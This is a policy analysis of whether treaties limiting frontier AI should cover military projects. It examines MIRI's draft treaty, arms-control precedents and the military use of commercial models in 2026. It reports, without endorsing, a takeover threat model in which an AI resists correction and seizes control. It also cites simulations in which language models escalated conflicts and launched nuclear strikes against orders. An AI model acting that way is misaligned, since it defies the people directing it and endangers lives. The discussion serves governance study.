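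The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty with commentary that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at every cognitive task).

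### Why the developer's identity would not matter

The argument starts from the fact that developers make AI models through an automated process, which adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet interpret those numbers well enough to know how the model will act in a new situation. A military laboratory would use the same process and be equally unable to predict what its model would do. If a model became capable enough to resist correction and its goals conflicted with its makers', it could take control away from everyone, including the country that built it.

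Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over opponents. On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too, so a military exemption is worthless even to the army that receives it. Scher compares further development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and argues for braking early because nobody knows where the edge is.

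This conclusion rests on the disputed premise that developers are unlikely to learn in time how to make such systems safe. Scher and colleagues say that they do not fully defend this premise. They rely partly on expert opinion, including a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. Such figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they apply to military projects as much as to commercial ones.

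Military AI systems already share the faults of civilian ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that AI weapons may misidentify targets in unfamiliar conditions or escalate a conflict unpredictably. It also notes that these weapons use models that developers first built for civilian purposes.

The argument is weaker for a model that stays under control but could help cause mass harm, for example by designing a pathogen. The danger then depends partly on who holds the model, and a government that trusts its army with nuclear weapons may also trust it with such a model. Opponents of an exemption can reply that software is easier to steal than a warhead and that other countries have no reason to share that trust. But the risk of theft supports strict security for military models more directly than it supports a ban on training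 them.

### The limits on training

Members of both houses of Congress had asked MIRI for concrete proposals, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have created an international agency under a council of 15 states. The November version gives control to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, which must both agree to any active decision. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and reviews training, and other countries join later.

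The limits depend on how many computing operations a developer uses for training:

| Operations used | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

The ban on new models starts at the level where Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. People could keep using them, because developers had released many of them publicly and nobody could recall the copies.

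Under the draft, each state promises "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A defence ministry is part of the state, so the promise binds it directly. Unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", whatever purpose the ministry gives.

The technical body can authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The list does not mention defence, although the last category could cover some military uses. Because the United States and China can each veto an exception, neither could obtain one for its own military without the other's consent.

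A limit on computation alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three annually. At that rate, after three years, 10^24 operations could train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as many. The draft therefore also bans some research on training general-purpose models and on more efficient chips, in government laboratories as well as private ones.

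### What armed forces could still do

The draft does not list permitted military uses, so an army could do anything the general limits allow. It could keep running existing models, including for intelligence analysis or targeting. It could also train small models without telling anyone and develop AI for specific applications, such as robots that do a particular job. The draft would not stop an army from letting permitted AI choose every target. It would limit how capable AI becomes, and it leaves most of the questions in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to other agreements.

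Scher and colleagues accepted the continued use of existing models because, in August 2025, they did not think that merely running those models could bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once a dangerous model exists, an agreement has to control its use as well as its training. Models have become much more capable since then, so an agreement that took effect now might have to restrict how militaries use the models they already have. Inspectors would find that use far harder to check than a large training run.

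Military data centres get special treatment but no exemption. Article VII lets the technical body vary its methods according to how sensitive a site is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". According to the commentary, intelligence agencies or militaries "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", some of which may have nothing to do with AI, and lighter methods would make the agreement easier to accept. But the commentary says "it would still be necessary to verify" that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work. It also notes that states might resent the unequal treatment. Arms control specialists call this kind of compromise managed access, in which a state shields its secrets at a site while still showing that it complies.

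The compromise may not be enough in the running example. The company could no longer train a new frontier model for anyone, but the defence ministry could keep its existing model and fine-tune it lightly without oversight. If the fine-tuning needed more than 10^22 operations, the ministry would have to report its code and training data, and inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the work in writing at the site. The technical body's staff would see the data only under supervision, with protections against copying. Even so, an American intelligence agency would need a Chinese inspector's signature before fine-tuning a model this extensively on its own secret files. Article VII allows flexibility in monitoring chips, but does not clearly extend it to these approvals.

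The draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. Under NSPM-11, the United States denies even its own suppliers an off-switch for military AI, so it would not readily share one with China, although its veto on the council would reduce the risk.

### Finding secret state projects

Chips are easier to find than software, so the draft relies mainly on monitoring chips. States would have to put any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Under the draft's assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. A military base with 100,000 H100s would reach the banned level in less than three hours, so exempting even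 one large site could defeat the limit.

Satellites and power records can reveal the largest sites. For smaller ones, the draft relies on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through channels that left records. But they also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and they accept that foreign intelligence services may be unable to see inside military facilities. The treaty text gives states 120 days to declare every covered group of chips, but an appendix allows two years to find the smallest.

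A state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. MIRI's earlier draft let a majority of the council order one. The November version requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own bases. Both would be fully bound on paper, but each could avoid the most intrusive check on its armed forces. If one refused an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services, though the refusal would itself arouse suspicion.

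The draft backs its inspections with the threat of force. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, other states may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. They must explain their actions publicly and stop once the threat has ended. The commentary argues that saying this openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to limit. The provision also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a false alarm about a military data centre could lead one nuclear power to attack another.

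### Other proposals that cover state projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way to constrain state AI projects without a treaty. Under their system of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and a legal exemption would not protect a project from sabotage. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably not be enough, because some powerful actors may want to win the race so badly that no threat would stop them.

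Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory call for diplomatic limits on military AI applications that seriously endanger public safety, deterrence or the global balance of power. Their position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defines military AI as systems that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. The paper focuses on these systems, while MIRI's draft applies regardless of who owns a model, but both would subject military AI to international limits.

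Part of their evidence comes from simulations in which language models made decisions for imaginary countries. In one experiment, all five models escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the problem and that models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders. The settings were artificial, and no army is known to give a chatbot such authority, but the results still undercut any assumption that greater capability alone makes a model safe for military work.

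Fujimoto and Benz are more cautious than MIRI about what states can verify now. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. AI has no equivalent test, and methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts. They conclude that AI researchers should help invent the missing tools. They also suggest that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now", and point to measures that build confidence through openness before states agree on limits. Their paper supports binding militaries eventually, but gives little support to the claim that governments could do so today.

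### How this differs from the human rights position

The civil society groups that criticised the Council of Europe's convention also oppose blanket exclusions, but they propose a limitation clause that would still let a government justify restricting a right. Such a clause suits harms that a court can weigh and partly repair, such as unjustified surveillance, but not human extinction, which no security interest could justify and no court could remedy. MIRI's draft therefore does not let governments plead necessity for a training run above the limit. The draft does use the phrase "necessary and proportionate", but to limit attacks on violators.

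The two approaches would also restrict different activities. A human rights treaty would restrict an intelligence agency's use of a small facial recognition model on protesters, while MIRI's draft would not. But a human rights treaty might let an army train an extremely powerful model as long as the army respected individual rights.

MIRI's plan could create human rights problems of its own. It calls on states to punish banned research and suggests that they interview AI researchers and monitor their employment. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power to abuse. A government could combine the two approaches by accepting both fixed limits on how capable models become and a duty to justify how its agencies use them.

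### Would the United States and China agree?

The main objection is that if the countries with the most advanced AI refuse to open military sites to one another, demanding full coverage may prevent a civilian agreement that might otherwise have been possible. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, but argue that it would if leaders understood the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction should make them act. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft adds that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure suddenly creates it.

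MIRI supports this reply with examples of wartime alliances. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. In those cases, however, the enemy was already visible and often attacking. MIRI acknowledges that critics could say superintelligence is neither a clear threat nor an external one, but expects the threat to become clearer with time.

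The reply assumes a great deal about how governments see the risk. In the scenario MIRI considers plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other is worried enough to hesitate. Suppose a military project brings a benefit *B* if it stays under control and a loss *L* if it does not, and the chance of losing control is *q*. Leaving rivals aside, its expected value is (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*. If *q* is 10 percent, the project is not worth pursuing once the loss is more than nine times the benefit, as human extinction surely would be. A government that puts *q* close to zero may reach the opposite conclusion and want an exemption. Even a frightened government would gain little by stopping unless its rival stopped too.

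American policy in 2026 does not fit MIRI's scenario, since the government wants security agencies to adopt frontier models quickly and American companies to keep their lead over China. MIRI argues elsewhere that an agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips could slow or disrupt projects outside it. Such a coalition could work around smaller states that refused to join, but the plan requires both the United States and China to take part.

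MIRI's other answer is to proceed in stages, which Scher and colleagues present as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and by tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other of large training runs. Next they would test inspection methods and negotiate binding limits. The full agreement would take effect only after these steps, and the halt would last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which could take decades.

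This path starts with a promise about how states use AI against each other, whereas Trager and colleagues' plan starts with companies. The new US–China incident channel resembles part of the second stage. The early stages could reduce the risk of no agreement, because governments could accept them without believing that superintelligence threatens human survival. Governments would still need to believe that to accept the later limits on their own military models.

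## How earlier treaties dealt with military activities

In earlier treaties, governments have given up whole categories of weapons and agreed to let foreign inspectors into military sites. These treaties disprove one argument against binding armed forces in an AI agreement, which is that states always exempt their militaries. But governments have also exempted armed forces from much milder rules, and states that accepted strict limits have often recovered some freedom by other means.

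### Treaties for civilian industries

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, sets the basic rules for international flights. Under Article 3, it covers only civil aircraft, not "state aircraft", meaning those used in military, customs and police services. Most AI laws have a narrower exclusion, which leaves the police covered.

The same aeroplane can be a civil aircraft on one flight and a state aircraft on the next, and four decades after the treaty, states still disagreed about how to tell the two apart. The *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, describes a complaint by the international pilots' federation that countries did not apply Article 3 uniformly. The federation was worried about crews who flew ordinary transport aircraft on military, police or customs work.

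Despite the exclusion, the convention sets some rules for military aircraft. They need permission to fly over another country, and governments must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they regulate their own military aircraft. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The following year governments amended the convention to say that states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, a rule aimed mainly at armed forces.

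The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) applies only to a "land-based civil nuclear power plant", which leaves out submarine reactors and reactors that make plutonium for weapons. Its duties are mild. States must license their plants, give a regulator enough authority and money, and write reports for the other parties to review. Secrecy alone does not explain the exclusion, because Article 27 lets states protect national security information, and they could have included military reactors without revealing much about them. More likely, nobody pressed for wider coverage, because Chernobyl had focused attention on power stations.

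The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others when an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border. It applies to any reactor "wherever located", including one in a warship, but notification of accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. A country downwind needs the warning no matter who owns the reactor. The same reasoning would apply to the new US–China channel for AI incidents, though it is still unclear whether that channel covers military systems.

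### Bans on biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no military exclusion because its main purpose is to restrain armed forces. Each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types and quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification. So an army may still grow a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, for example.

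The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The case shows that a government may sign a total ban partly because nobody can check whether it complies.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opened for signature in 1993, has much stronger checks, including inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article I, states promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. Any state that had them was required to declare them within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that state, and to destroy them within ten years of the treaty first taking effect.

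Because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them according to purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, research, protection against chemical attack, and military uses that do not rely on the chemical's toxicity, such as fueling rockets.

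The AI Act's military exclusion also depends on purpose, but the convention adds a check on quantity. A ministry that held 50 tonnes of nerve agent could not plausibly claim to need it for testing gas masks. The convention is also stricter with armies than with police, the reverse of the AI Act. It lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare.

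The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good but imperfect record. The United States and Russia both missed their deadlines for destroying their stockpiles, but in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered the weapons it had declared, yet international investigators later blamed its forces for further chemical attacks.

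### Managed access in chemical inspections

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a "challenge" inspection of a site in another party's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls this right a key element of the treaty's compliance checks. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. By contrast, MIRI's latest draft AI treaty would let either the United States or China block an inspection.

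*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the convention's procedure for inspections that one state requests in another. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. No inspector may be a national of either state. If the inspected state and the team disagree about the site's boundary, the state has up to 36 hours to bring the team there, and they can then negotiate for another 72. Access may therefore start as late as four and a half days after the team arrives in the country. In the meantime, the inspectors can record vehicles leaving the site and take air and soil samples around it.

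Inside the site, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. This is called managed access, and the annex expressly gives the state a right to protect its national security.

A state may not use that right "to conceal evasion of its obligations", and wherever it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This resembles a limitation clause because the site stays under the treaty and the state has to make up for what it withholds.

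No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. After the US-led missile strikes of April 2018, Paul Walker of Green Cross International asked why the United States had not first requested an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons facilities to bomb them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up his question. The procedure is good evidence that governments will agree to open military sites under managed access, but not that managed access detects violations. Routine inspections have a stronger record, since OPCW staff checked declared military stockpiles and verified their destruction.

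### Nuclear safeguards

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) restricts some countries' armed forces much more than others'. It recognises five states as nuclear powers, and all its other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They must also accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

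The NPT does not prohibit non-nuclear-weapon states from using nuclear energy for some military purposes, such as powering submarines. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, therefore covers material in "all peaceful nuclear activities" and deals with permitted military uses in paragraph 14. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, reports that the negotiators mentioned naval propulsion as one such use.

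A state that wants to withdraw material from safeguards under paragraph 14 must first tell the agency what activity the material is for. It must make clear that no promise limits the material to peaceful use, and that the material will not be used for weapons while safeguards are off. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

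The agency must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, points out that the ban on nuclear weapons still applies to fuel in a naval reactor, but if safeguards do not apply, the agency cannot readily verify that the fuel stays there. He thinks this could, in some circumstances, jeopardise the purpose of the NPT.

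The gap mattered little while no state used the paragraph. That may change with AUKUS, the plan by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. A critical paper that the IAEA circulated in 2023 said the project was expected to use at least two tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, and that the agency had no experience of suspending safeguards in this way. By the agency's rule of thumb, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in such material could be enough for a bomb, so two tonnes could be enough for more than 70. Another paper, which the IAEA circulated in 2025, argued that the project could damage the credibility of the whole safeguards system.

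Both papers present one side of the dispute. The three governments reply that Australia will receive the fuel in sealed reactors, will not enrich or reprocess uranium for the submarines, and is working with the agency on how to verify this. Paragraph 14 still shows that a small exemption written for a use few states could afford can become important decades later.

### Climate agreements

Climate treaties cover armed forces only in part, even though a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a tank or a lorry.

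The 1997 Kyoto Protocol exempted only some military emissions, though people often say it exempted the military as a whole. The targets for industrialised countries generally included fuel that their forces burned at home. A decision that governments adopted alongside the protocol excluded two categories from national totals and had countries report them separately. These were fuel sold for international shipping and aviation, and emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Only the second exclusion was specifically military, and American negotiators had pushed for it at the Pentagon's urging. The United States never ratified the protocol, so the concession did not secure its membership.

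The 2015 Paris Agreement contains no military exemption, but each country sets its own target and can decide how much of its armed forces' emissions the target covers. Publishing a full military total is voluntary in practice, because the reporting rules don't require a separate one and let governments merge military fuel with other categories or treat the figures as confidential.

These gaps weaken the climate treaties, but cuts elsewhere still help because armed forces produce, by most estimates, only a small share of the world's emissions. A similar gap could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement meant to prevent a single catastrophic model, because one exempt project could cause the whole harm.

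### Exemptions added outside the main treaty

A state can accept a treaty and still regain much of the freedom it gave up through a side agreement or its own law. The best-documented examples come from the United States.

As one of the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers, the United States has no duty to accept safeguards. President Johnson offered in 1967 to accept them anyway, except on activities with "direct national security significance". Countries such as Germany and Japan had feared that inspections would raise their costs and expose their commercial secrets, while American companies would face neither problem. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), a presidential submission to the Senate, the offer was critical to getting those countries to accept the NPT.

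The United States repeated the approach in the 1990s. After inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, governments negotiated a model Additional Protocol that gives the agency more information and wider access. The American version adds Article 1.b, which lets the United States exclude any activity, location or information of direct national security significance. According to the documents sent to the Senate, it has "sole discretion" to decide what qualifies. The exclusion can even cover some activities at civilian nuclear sites. Article 1.c also allows managed access on national security grounds, a right that states without nuclear weapons do not have.

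American law further strengthens the exclusion. According to Congress's findings in OpenJurist's *22 USC 8101*, the United States will not allow inspections of anything with direct national security significance or make declarations about it. *National security exclusion*, a defence procurement rule, notes that the United States can declare exclusions unilaterally and directs Pentagon programme managers to carry out a security assessment when a contractor says it has to report an activity under the protocol.

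This clause is about as close to purely self-judging as a treaty clause comes, but it does little damage to the protocol. Inspectors look for secret weapons programmes in countries that have promised not to have them, and the United States has made no such promise. It joined as a gesture to reassure other countries. A similar clause would do far more damage to an agreement limiting American and Chinese models, because those two countries' projects would most need checking.

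The chemical weapons example is harder to defend. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the United States. The convention lets a state manage inspectors' access but not deny it. It also forbids reservations to its articles, so Congress used domestic law to claim a power that the United States could not have reserved when it joined. Using that power would probably breach the treaty and give every other party an argument for refusing inspections.

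Security concerns can also stop governments from creating an inspection system at all. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspections might expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The ban still applies in full to the American military, but no one has the right to check routinely whether it complies.

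### Withdrawal for "supreme interests"

Many arms control treaties let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The NPT and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons all have versions of this clause, as did the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, and the state has to explain them in its notice of withdrawal, but it decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at risk.

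President George W. Bush used the clause in December 2001 to withdraw the United States from the ABM Treaty, effective six months later. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. The dispute did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and it tested one in 2006.

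A military exemption is more dangerous than a withdrawal clause in one important way, because an exempt project can continue in secret while rivals believe the agreement is working. A state that withdraws must announce it, which gives the others time to respond and frees them from their duties towards it.

How much the warning helps depends on its length. The NPT requires three months' notice. Finke recommends four for an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. That would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that earlier researchers studied. It might also be too long, because Finke's calculation assumes that a state would have to build new facilities to catch up. A state that already had a large data centre could start a forbidden training run on the day it gave notice, or before.

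### Reviewing a security claim

Trade law is the best test of whether outsiders can check a government's claim that security justifies breaking a rule. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take security measures "which it considers necessary", but only in listed circumstances, including trade in arms, supplies for a military establishment, and a "war or other emergency in international relations".

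Russia relied on the last of these after it restricted goods travelling from Ukraine across Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia offered no detailed defence of the restrictions and argued that it alone could judge its security needs. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the panel could not review the matter.

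The panel disagreed in April 2019. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, sets out the panel's reasoning. The words "which it considers" let a government judge whether its action is necessary, but whether an emergency exists is an objective fact for the panel to determine. Here the panel pointed to international concern over the conflict, other countries' sanctions on Russia, and a UN General Assembly resolution that recognised an armed conflict.

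The panel also required good faith, so Russia had to describe its security interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine. Its restrictions needed only a plausible link to the emergency. Russia met both requirements and won. The panel found that, without the security clause, Ukraine would have established a prima facie case that the main restrictions broke the rules.

Third World Network reports that in December 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The panels were not persuaded that the state of the world steel market amounted to an emergency in international relations.

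The losses did not force the United States to change anything. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) records that the United States appealed the following month. A panel report has no legal effect while an appeal is pending, and the WTO's appeals body had stopped working in 2019 because the United States would not agree to new members. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* explains that the United States has appealed every ruling it lost on the security exception "into the legal void". Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time in 2026.

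The United States also wants to change how members read the clause. In March 2026 it proposed that panels should only note that a government had invoked the security exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares this with a Biden proposal of December 2024, which would also have ended review by panels but stressed that an affected country could still seek "rebalancing", a form of compensation. It was unclear whether the Trump administration still supported that part. In July *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, objected that only powerful members could use such immunity.

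The Russian case offers a useful way to draft a security clause for an AI agreement. If the clause applies only in defined emergencies, a tribunal can check whether one exists without seeing military secrets. But the American cases show that review depends on a tribunal that the strongest member cannot disable, and the United States has argued under two presidents that nobody should review security claims.

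### What the cases support

| Treaty | What it regulates | Military coverage | Later or indirect exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention (1944) | International civil aviation | Military aircraft mostly excluded | None; a 1984 amendment restricts attacks on civil aircraft |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (1947) | Trade in goods | Security exception, including for military supplies | The United States wants to end review of security claims |
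| NPT (1968) and its safeguards | Spread of nuclear weapons | Most states' forces may not have them; other military nuclear uses allowed | Paragraph 14; US exclusion in its Additional Protocol; withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | Covered | No inspections; withdrawal |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Covered | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Early Notification Convention (1986) | Warnings of nuclear accidents | Reactors covered; weapons optional | None comparable |
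| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemical weapons | Covered; military uses that do not rely on toxicity allowed | US law on refusing inspections; withdrawal |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Safety of nuclear power plants | Excluded | None needed |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Greenhouse gases | Partly covered | Some multilateral operations left out of national totals |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Greenhouse gases | No exclusion, but states set their own targets | Separate military reporting voluntary |

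Whether a treaty covers armed forces depends mostly on what it is meant to prevent. Governments left armed forces out of agreements on airline routes and power stations, which could achieve most of their aims without covering the military. They included armed forces where military activity was the danger, as with nerve gas, or where the harm would cross borders whoever caused it, as with a reactor accident. This suggests that a frontier AI agreement would be more likely to cover armed forces if it targeted a capability that governments fear in each other's hands than if it dealt with how companies test commercial products.

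The treaties that do bind armed forces banned particular weapons but did not restrict other military activity, and most allowed a state to withdraw. Where inspectors could enter military sites, the state could usually hide things unrelated to the treaty. Governments are likely to ask for similar terms if an AI agreement is proposed that fully covers military activities.

Ten well-known treaties are a small sample, and they are not independent. For example, the safeguards system exists because of the NPT, and the Chemical Weapons Convention built on the Biological Weapons Convention. A different selection could also change the results. Including the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, which excludes warships, would make exclusions look more common. More importantly, a list of treaties leaves out negotiations that failed because governments refused to bind their armed forces. The indirect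 exemptions are mostly American, but that may be because the United States publishes its laws and debates them openly. Other governments may be just as unwilling to admit inspectors.

The weapons bans are also an easy test of whether treaties can restrict military activities, because the leading powers had already lost much of their interest in the weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme in 1969, before the biological weapons treaty existed, and in 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the chemical stockpile. Armed forces want more frontier AI, however, as NSPM-11 shows. The ABM Treaty is a better comparison, since both sides gave up defences they might have wanted. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

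AI is harder to define and to search for than a chemical weapon. A chemist can test a sample for a nerve agent, and the quantity found helps show what it was for, but inspectors cannot infer a general-purpose model's purpose from the number of copies. The timetable for chemical inspections would also help a violator, who could delete a model long before the 108 hours had passed. They could also carry it out, since a model's weights can fit on a few portable drives and the rules do not allow inspectors to search people leaving the site. The chemical procedures would therefore work better for limits on computing equipment than for limits on models.

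## Whether an agreement can work if military AI is exempt

If an agreement exempts military AI, someone has to decide what counts as military, and rival governments need some way to check that decision. This matters little if the agreement only requires safety plans and incident reports from companies, since those duties still work when military AI is exempt, but it matters much more if the agreement limits how capable anyone's models may become.

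### Why AI is harder to separate than aircraft

The Chicago Convention's exclusion of military aircraft has survived disputes about which flights count as military, partly because misclassifying a flight rarely does much harm. An aircraft makes only one flight at a time, air traffic controllers can usually track it, and airlines have no use for fighter jets.

A frontier model is a file of numbers, so a company can give a defence ministry a copy and keep selling the same model to other customers. The same chips can train a model for drug discovery one week and one for cyberattacks the next, and a visitor to the building would notice no difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, or to designing and making its chips, in the hundreds to thousands. Civilian and military projects would hire from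 the same small pool, and an engineer who found a better training method on an exempt project would take that knowledge to the next one.

A project can therefore switch between civilian and military purposes without any physical change. A government might put a civilian project under military command to escape a limit, or train a model under the exemption and later sell it to civilians. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for lessons in nuclear safeguards, which mainly guard against moves from civilian to military use. An AI agreement with a military exemption would also need a way to detect models moving from military to civilian use, since a model trained past the civilian limit would be just as capable in civilian hands.

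### Commercial models in the Iran war

In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, the US military used at least two general-purpose models from companies that sell to the public. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had embedded Claude in its targeting platform. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the US government has said its forces used Grok in strikes.

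One strike killed about 120 children at a school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in it. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It is still unknown whether any model contributed. Anthropic would have had little to disclose under an agreement that relied on developers to report serious incidents.

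The company apparently could see more of an adversary's use of Claude than of the Pentagon's. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported the company's disclosure that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. If that attempt came through an ordinary commercial account, the developer's civilian safeguards covered it. The developer could not see the Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks. An exemption for military use would make that difference part of the agreement.

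### The request to pause cryptography research

In the Iran case, a civilian product was used in war. In events that became public in December 2026, civilian research gained intelligence value while it was still in the laboratory.

Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing models before release when their researchers discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that the internet relies on for security. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), saying that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government and restricted access to the results.

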